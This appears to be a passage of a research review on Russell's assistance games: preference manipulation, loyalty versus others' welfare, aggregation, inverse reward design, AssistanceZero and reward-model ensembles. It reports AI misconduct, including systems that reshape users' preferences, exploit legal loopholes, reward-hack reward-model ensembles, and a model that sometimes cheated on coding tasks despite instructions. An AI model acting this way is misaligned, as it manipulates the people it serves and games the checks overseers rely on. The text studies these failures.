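They proved a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is irreversible and the machine's actions have predictable effects. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, a machine that looks far enough ahead will always make the change. Even if changing Alice's tastes caused her 300 units of misery, the assistant would recover that loss in 100 months.

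Planning further ahead can also remove a machine's incentive to influence people. A recommender that considers only the next click will favour clickbait, but one that plans further ahead will avoid it, because users learn to distrust the recommendations. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. But foresight helps only when the influence eventually lowers the machine's reward, and Bob's conversion raises it permanently. More capable machines can also influence people in more ways. On balance, greater capability makes this problem worse when a machine is rewarded for how satisfied people are at the time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want.

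### Which version of a person should judge

Judging the machine by the preferences people had at the start would solve the problem for Alice but might not for Bob. Alice's assistant would leave her alone, because her initial preferences score that outcome 5 and the alternative 1. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the machine learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and would try to restore his belief if he began to have doubts.

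Optimising for a person's initial preferences can even give a machine an incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

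Russell (2022) asked whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a weighted average of past, present and future selves in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020). To apply this to Alice, we also need to know how she would value her present life if she had her new tastes. Suppose she would value it at 2.

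| | By her present tastes | By her new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her tastes alone | 5 | 2 |
| Change them | 1 | 8 |

The assistant should leave her alone only if her present tastes get more than 60% of the weight. It is hard to say why 60% should be the right share, or why a self that will exist only if the assistant creates it should get any weight.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing the judge. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the machine could often do nothing. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person that the machine could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction. No version is then worse off than without the machine, which protects Alice, but the rule would also forbid teaching a child to love books if she would now rather not learn to read. Under this rule, a more capable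 machine has more plans to choose from, but it can also produce more versions of the person, any of which can veto a plan.

Russell defines preferences over complete futures, which offers a partial defence against manipulation. If Alice objects to being manipulated, her assistant should count that against any future in which it manipulates her. This works for changes she already knows she would reject, but it helps less with changes she would reject today and be glad of later, because her present and later preferences still conflict.

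*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning from genuine changes in values. Learning is easier to deal with. If Alice stops wanting a dish because she discovers that it contains nuts, the assistant can serve the preferences she would have if she were well informed, and a more capable assistant should be better at working those out. But when someone's values change through upbringing, habit or a new way of life, the later values needn't be better informed than the earlier ones, and more knowledge of the facts does not settle which should count.

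### Serving one person at others' expense

Even if a person's preferences never change, a machine that serves them perfectly may be bad for everyone else. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. Robbie might steal for her in ways nobody could detect. If we could prevent outright crimes, it would still find countless legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense, such as pushing into queues. People seldom exploit such loopholes on a large scale, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't clever enough to find the loopholes.

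The following figures are invented:

| Robbie's plan | Harriet | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Push into queues | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Exploit a gap in the law | 6 | −20 | −14 |

As Robbie becomes able to find the later plans, Harriet's gain rises from 3 to 6, as the theorems imply, but the total falls from 3 to −14. Other people's interests are like the attributes missing from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies, so a machine loyal only to its owner has an incentive to sacrifice them whenever this helps the owner.

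The economist Robin Hanson replies in a review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, Hanson argues, the other robots would watch for violations and work together to discourage them. Cheating would then be no worse than it is with clever human servants. His reply works well for theft, where the rules are clear and the victims have robots too. It is weaker for legal loopholes, which every robot has a reason to exploit until somebody changes the law. His reply also suggests that the harm depends less on how capable Robbie is than on how far ahead it is of the machines protecting everyone else.

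A robot that cared equally about everyone would have the opposite fault. In Russell's story, Harriet comes home hungry, and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. He also thinks society might compensate her when it wants Robbie to help others. Hanson objects that giving Harriet's interests any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her.

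A calculation supports Hanson. Suppose cooking dinner would do Harriet 1 unit of good, and Robbie could do 100 units of good in Somalia in the same time. Robbie will stay and cook only if it gives her welfare more than 100 times the weight of a stranger's. But with that weight, it would also do 100 units of harm to strangers to gain her 1 unit. The problem gets worse as Robbie becomes more capable, because the more good it could do elsewhere, the more weight it must give Harriet's welfare to stay home. A reader of Hanson's review suggests treating harming people differently from failing to help them, so that Robbie could stay and cook without being free to steal.

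### Adding up what people want

A machine that serves many people has to combine their preferences somehow. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, there is only one way to do it. Suppose each person and the machine all maximise expected utility, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Then the machine's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

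U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post, warns that a machine may make choices that are bad for everyone if it combines people's preferences in any way other than adding up their utilities. Suppose a machine maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. It can give two people 2 units of utility each, or toss a coin and give one of them 10 and the other nothing. The toss always leaves someone with nothing, so the machine gives them 2 each. But both would have preferred the toss, which gives each of them 5 on average. An egalitarian may reply that the result matters more than the odds, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a rational machine has to maximise expected utility.

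Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, though the theorem doesn't require this. The theorem does assume that everyone holds the same beliefs about the future. In Russell's example, Alice wants to go to the cinema and expects rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and expects sun. Both are happy with a plan to go to the cinema if it rains and the beach if it's sunny, because each expects to get their way. According to slides for a talk by Russell published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), the weights in general come to depend on whose predictions prove correct. If Alice gives rain a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%, equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour after one wet day and 81 to 1 after two. Greater capability could ease this problem, since people who trusted a good forecaster would disagree less about the future.

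*People's utilities may not be comparable.* Alice would swap one lollipop for avoiding one pinprick whether she values them at 1 and −1 or at 1,000 and −1,000. Her choices would be the same either way, but the difference could determine whether a machine helps her or Bob. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons thought that nobody could ever find out which values were hers. But Russell suspects that people's scales don't differ by very large factors, and that machines could learn about them from observation and neuroscience.

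Better knowledge would help if he is right, but more power could make the problem worse. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, someone whose pleasures and pains are so intense that a machine maximising total utility would give him everybody else's resources. A machine that could change people's preferences might raise the total by creating such a person. It could also change how many people there are, and philosophers disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes.

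*Some people want others to suffer.* Russell models concern for others with a caring factor. Let A and B be Alice's and Bob's own well-being. Alice's utility is A + cB, where c is how much she cares about Bob, and Bob's is B + dA. A machine that adds the two maximises

(1 + d)A + (1 + c)B.

If Bob is indifferent to Alice and Alice hates him enough for her caring factor c to be −2, the sum is A − B. The machine will then make Bob as miserable as it can, even if this does nothing for Alice's own well-being. Milder hatred has the same effect if enough people share it, since the caring factors of a hundred people at −0.02 each also add up to −2. The stronger the machine, the more fully it could satisfy such preferences. Harsanyi proposed ignoring them, which protects Bob but requires someone to decide which preferences are malicious.

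*Some people want to be better off than others.* If Alice also cares about how far ahead of Bob she is, her utility might be A + 2(A − B). If Bob feels the same about her, the comparisons cancel out and their utilities sum to A + B. But if only Alice compares, the sum is 3A − B, and the machine can again raise it by hurting Bob. In the formula, her wish to be ahead looks just like malice, though most people would judge it less harshly. More capable machines couldn't satisfy this wish for everyone, because even if they built every family a bigger house, they couldn't make every house the biggest in the street.

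### People who mislead the machine

In an assistance game with one person, that person has no reason to mislead the machine, because both have the same objective. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that people can have a reason to mislead a machine that serves several of them, because it maximises the sum of their payoffs while each person wants to maximise their own.

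Suppose a robot learns what temperature to keep a room at by averaging the settings Alice and Bob choose. Alice wants 20 degrees and Bob wants 24, so if both choose honestly, the robot sets it to 22. If Bob chooses 28 instead, the average is 24, which is what he wants. Fickinger and colleagues found that people can quickly work out the best way to mislead a common type of learning algorithm, usually by exaggerating. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits how far better design can help. Roughly, the only methods that never reward dishonesty limit the result to two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of these kinds.

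Their remedy is to learn from choices that have consequences for the people who make them. If Bob has to sit in the room at 28 degrees, exaggerating leaves him worse off. They prove that if this loss is large enough compared with what he could gain from the robot's later behaviour, honesty is always best. A smaller loss still helps. In a vote by three people on three options, giving people a direct stake in their own choices cut the share of cases open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

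Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the work, note that people care less about what they lose during their own demonstrations when the robot acts more often afterwards. Suppose Bob's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 24 degrees, and he demonstrates for one day while Alice stays honest. If the robot then controls the room for one day, his best choice is to demonstrate 24.8 degrees, and if it controls the room for 36 days, his best choice is 27.6. The more a machine does for people after learning from them, the more they gain by misleading it, so in this respect greater capability makes the problem worse.

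### When getting what you want is bad for you

Everything so far measures how well people do by their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target. People construct their preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, so preferences are evidence of what matters to them but can be poor evidence. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Someone who has always been poor may have learned to want very little, and a machine that satisfied her preferences would leave her poor.

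Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people can't always rank their options. Someone choosing between music and law may think that neither career is better, but also that they aren't exactly equal. A machine that scores each career will pick one for her anyway. A good assistant would explain what each life would be like and leave the choice to her. They accept that a single score works for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people will trade comfort against time. For general assistants, they would replace preferences with standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people it affects. An assistant could then favour its user, but not by harming others.

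If they are right, the payoff in an assistance game is itself a proxy. A machine could learn Alice's preferences perfectly and satisfy them better every year while her life got worse. Russell's machine that won't tie people's shoelaces addresses one version of this danger, in which people lose their skills and sense of purpose. But he also fears that people, finding effort tiring, will design machines to be slightly more helpful than they would otherwise be. This temptation grows as machines become more capable, because they can take over more of what people do.

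The main argument for keeping preferences as the target is that the alternatives give someone else power over Alice's life. Harsanyi wrote that in judging what is good for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Russell agrees that AI researchers should not decide what people ought to want. The researchers' theory of Alice's welfare would also be a proxy, and probably a worse one, since they know less about her life than she does. If she complained, a machine designed to optimise for that theory could treat her complaint as further evidence that she needed correcting, and a more capable machine would be better at overriding her.

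Harsanyi allowed that short-term desires can contradict someone's deeper preferences, which makes his position less extreme than it sounds. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, can get help without anyone overruling her. The remaining dispute is about people who, even when well informed, want things that seem bad for them. Their preferences seem safer to optimise for when they can see the results and change their minds, but are a poor guide when the machine or a lifetime of deprivation has shaped what they want.

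With negotiated standards, neither the user nor the designer decides alone, but people may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree more easily on rules for an assistant than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that machines could sometimes follow rules that people would have agreed to. But rules can have gaps, and a more capable assistant is more likely to find them. For instance, a ban on lying wouldn't stop it from changing Alice's tastes by showing her only carefully chosen truths.

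## Systems built to be uncertain about what people want

Most of the support for Russell's second claim is mathematical, because few researchers have built machines that are uncertain about their objectives. Those who have tried had to find ways for a machine to represent everything a person might want and predict how she would behave.

### A stated reward as evidence

A standard robot treats the reward function an engineer writes as the definition of its task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead have the robot treat it as evidence about what the engineer wanted in the situations she had in mind.

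They assume that engineers tend to choose rewards that work well in testing. The probability that an engineer writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing),

where β measures her skill. If β is 1, she is about 20 times as likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour worth 5 to her as one that leads to behaviour worth 2. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the reward she wrote to the preferences she might have.

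In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain no lava. Her reward would have worked equally well in those tests whether she loved lava or hated it, so the robot learns her preferences about dirt and grass but remains unsure about lava.

This uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose unfamiliar ground is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and crossing it saves travel time worth 4. Crossing is worth 4 on average and going round is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot judge each step by the worst of a sample of plausible rewards, so it goes round.

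On test maps that were 5% lava, these cautious robots entered the lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the engineer's reward depended on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The program could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal robots. The sorting made it harder for the cautious robots to work out what the engineer might have wanted.

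The cautious robot would also go around unfamiliar gold. In the invented example, it would do better to ask the engineer about the new ground, because she would tell it to cross in two of the three cases, for an average of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

The method can correct for errors in the engineer's reward in situations she never tested, but not in those she did. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit the assumption that her reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment. The robot's prior must also include something close to her true preferences.

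### Building a house without seeing the plan

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, approximately solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, an assistant helps a human build a house from blocks in the video game Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one. An assistant that is 60% sure a block is correct therefore gains 0.2 points on average by placing it, while one that is only 40% sure would lose 0.2 and should wait for more evidence.

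Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

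Their solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. It separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do:

1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done. It predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, suggests actions for the assistant, and estimates how many points are still to come.
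2. A search imagines one of the assistant's actions and a likely human response.
3. It scores the result by averaging over the houses the human might have in mind.
4. It repeats this many times, concentrating on promising actions, and favours the action it has tried most.
5. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network to suggest what the search chose and to predict the real plans, human actions and scores more accurately.

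Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| The same, after extensive tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

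Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by imitation, which is how developers start training chatbots. It learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from nine sessions in which an experienced player helped someone. A more skilful simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone. The imitation-trained assistant saved this human 4 actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game.

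Sixteen people then each built a house with no assistant, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break similar ones.

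This is the best evidence so far that a machine can be useful while it is uncertain about a complicated goal. But the game satisfies most of the theory's assumptions by design. Each participant had a fixed plan, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the network learned from the true plans during training. Designers have no comparable record of what people want from a general-purpose assistant. The trial also didn't test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

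### Reading people's actions

AssistanceZero also needs a model of how people behave, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Real people had built 42% of a house after five minutes, but a simulated human trained only to score well had built 96%. Assistants trained with this kind of simulated human performed worst. The best assistants trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, and one of these models had built 44% in the same time.

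Even an accurate model of someone working alone can mislead an assistant. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot and a human who have stacked two blocks and could turn them into either of two shapes. The human wants the one whose next block must go at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in the shape she wants. If she places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

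0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the other shape, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she places a block on top, the robot completes the wrong shape by adding one at the side. She can't prevent this in that turn, even though the robot is uncertain about which shape she wants, updates correctly and assumes that she never makes mistakes.

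Lazarski and Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that she chooses her actions partly to be understood. She could have built upwards to show that she wanted the other shape, so when she places a block at the side, the robot now infers that she wants the first. They prove that one round of this reasoning reaches the best joint strategy in games where the human's first action can reveal her goal.

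In most games, people and assistants have to learn to work together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives methods for both to learn over many rounds and eventually earn at least about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This matters for the argument that extra capability can't hurt, because that argument compared the best joint strategies before and after an upgrade. If an upgrade raises the best possible payoff from 10 to 12, the guaranteed payoff rises from about 6.3 to 7.6. But a pair that was earning 9 before the upgrade could fall to 7.6 without violating the guarantee.

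### Several reward models instead of one

Chatbot developers can get a cheaper estimate of uncertainty by training several reward models, known as an *ensemble*. If the models disagree about an answer, some of them must be wrong. Here are invented scores for three answers:

| Answer | True quality | Three models' scores | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 |
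| B | 3 | 3, 4, 14 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |

Ranking by average score puts B above A because one model scores B far too high, while ranking by lowest score puts A first. Neither rule protects against C, which all three models score too high by the same amount.

Experiments show the same strengths and weaknesses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports tests that selected the best of up to 12,500 answers by combining scores from several reward models. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented any visible overoptimisation. Using the average score failed to prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a chatbot that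 optimises the average score quickly finds answers like B, which fool some but not all of the models.

Answers like C are harder to prevent. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models made similar errors. Ensembles worked less well when their models differed only in fine-tuning than when they differed from the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

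Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance s and an independent part with variance v. The average of n models then has an error variance of s + v/n. If s is 1 and v is 3, going from one model to five cuts the variance from 4 to 1.6, but no number of models can bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for the trained chatbot. With unbiased reward models, the chatbot's shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but if the models share a bias, adding more of them never eliminates the shortfall.

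Disagreement between the models reveals only the independent part of their error. This may explain why Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error, an earlier result that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews. They suspected this was partly because all the ensemble's members came from the same language model.

Once developers choose a rule for combining the scores, the ensemble becomes a single fixed objective. It may be a better one, but it gives the chatbot no reason to ask people anything or to let them stop it. The chatbot would have such a reason only if it expected to learn something from them.

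### Whether language models ask

Someone who asks a chatbot who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* could mean the 1947 film or any of several remakes. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models often recognise such ambiguity when asked to judge it, but when given only the question, they overwhelmingly answer without asking for clarification. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask.

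*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models this situation as an assistance game. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists several things the user might mean and estimates how well each fits the conversation. It then predicts how the user would reply to a possible question and how much the reply would improve its answer. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the penalty for asking.

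In tests on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when given examples of other users. It outperformed a model fine-tuned to ask questions, which satisfied 44%, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR's main gain was in efficiency. With a small model, it scored 0.54 for correctness after about two questions, while a standard agent took nearly four to reach the same score. REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer. At its highest word limit, it went from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. The users in these tests were language models. Human judges who read 89 of the conversations agreed with the simulated user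 81% of the time about whether the final answer was satisfactory.

Greater capability does not seem to make ordinary agents ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before responding. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its correctness rose only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in other models, and suggest that extra reasoning goes into improving the answer rather than deciding whether to ask.

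An agent can also handle an ambiguous question by answering several interpretations instead of asking which one the user meant. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by listing four versions and their actors. Such answers scored better than REVOIR's, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. This approach suits factual questions but not irreversible actions, because an agent can't both delete a file and keep it.

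### Between the standard model and the assistance game

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use people's judgements to estimate an objective, called the reward model, and then train a chatbot to optimise it, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. The reward model stays fixed during each round of training, so this stage follows the standard model. Developers may update the reward model between rounds, but the chatbot has no part in that decision.

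In use, the same chatbot can behave like a player in an assistance game. It starts without knowing what the user wants, learns from her instructions and changes course when she corrects it. It does this because training rewarded such behaviour, but it need not estimate what it might learn by asking. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training even discourages questions, because people rate single responses and an answer tends to look more helpful than a question.

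The difference matters when an instruction conflicts with what training rewarded. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, usually obeyed an explicit instruction not to cheat on impossible coding tasks, but in some runs it cheated anyway, evidently because habits from training or other aims outweighed the instruction. A machine that treated the instruction as strong evidence about its only goal would have had no reason to cheat.

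Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots through assistance games. A simulated user would have a hidden task, the chatbot would talk to the user over several turns, and a separate judge that knew the task would score the result, so the chatbot would gain nothing by fooling the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training of this kind, with conversations of up to five turns and a judge that knows what the user wants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports better results, with much less computation, when the reward comes from the simulated user. That may reintroduce a risk that the separate judge was meant to remove, because an assistant could gain by misleading the user if the feedback depended on the user's beliefs.

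Another approach avoids estimating preferences. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to increase its user's *empowerment*, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants. It learned to leave important decisions to her. In a trial, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. Such an assistant leaves the user in control because its objective rewards doing so, whether or not it is uncertain about what she wants.

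### Varying capability alone

No published experiment appears to have tested Russell's second claim directly. To do so, researchers would have to make an assistant more capable, keep its uncertainty about what people want the same, and measure how well people fare.

AssistanceZero comes closest to testing better optimisation without also changing the system's beliefs about what people want. Removing its search left its predictions about the house unchanged, and the human did equally well with or without the search. But the network had already learned to choose what the search would have chosen, so removing it hardly reduced the system's capability. AssistanceZero also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, but it had learned to predict the goal as well as to plan, so the advantage may not come from better planning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on several language models, but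 each model formed its own beliefs about the user. The tests with GPT-5.4-mini have the same problem, because extra reasoning can also change a model's beliefs.

The Minecraft game would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could freeze the network's predictions, remove its suggested actions and vary only how far the search looks ahead. They could then compare results on houses like those in training with results on houses to which the network gives almost no probability. If the theory is right, more search should help people, or at least not hurt them, when the predictions are accurate. With the unfamiliar houses, more search might make the assistant build the wrong house more efficiently.
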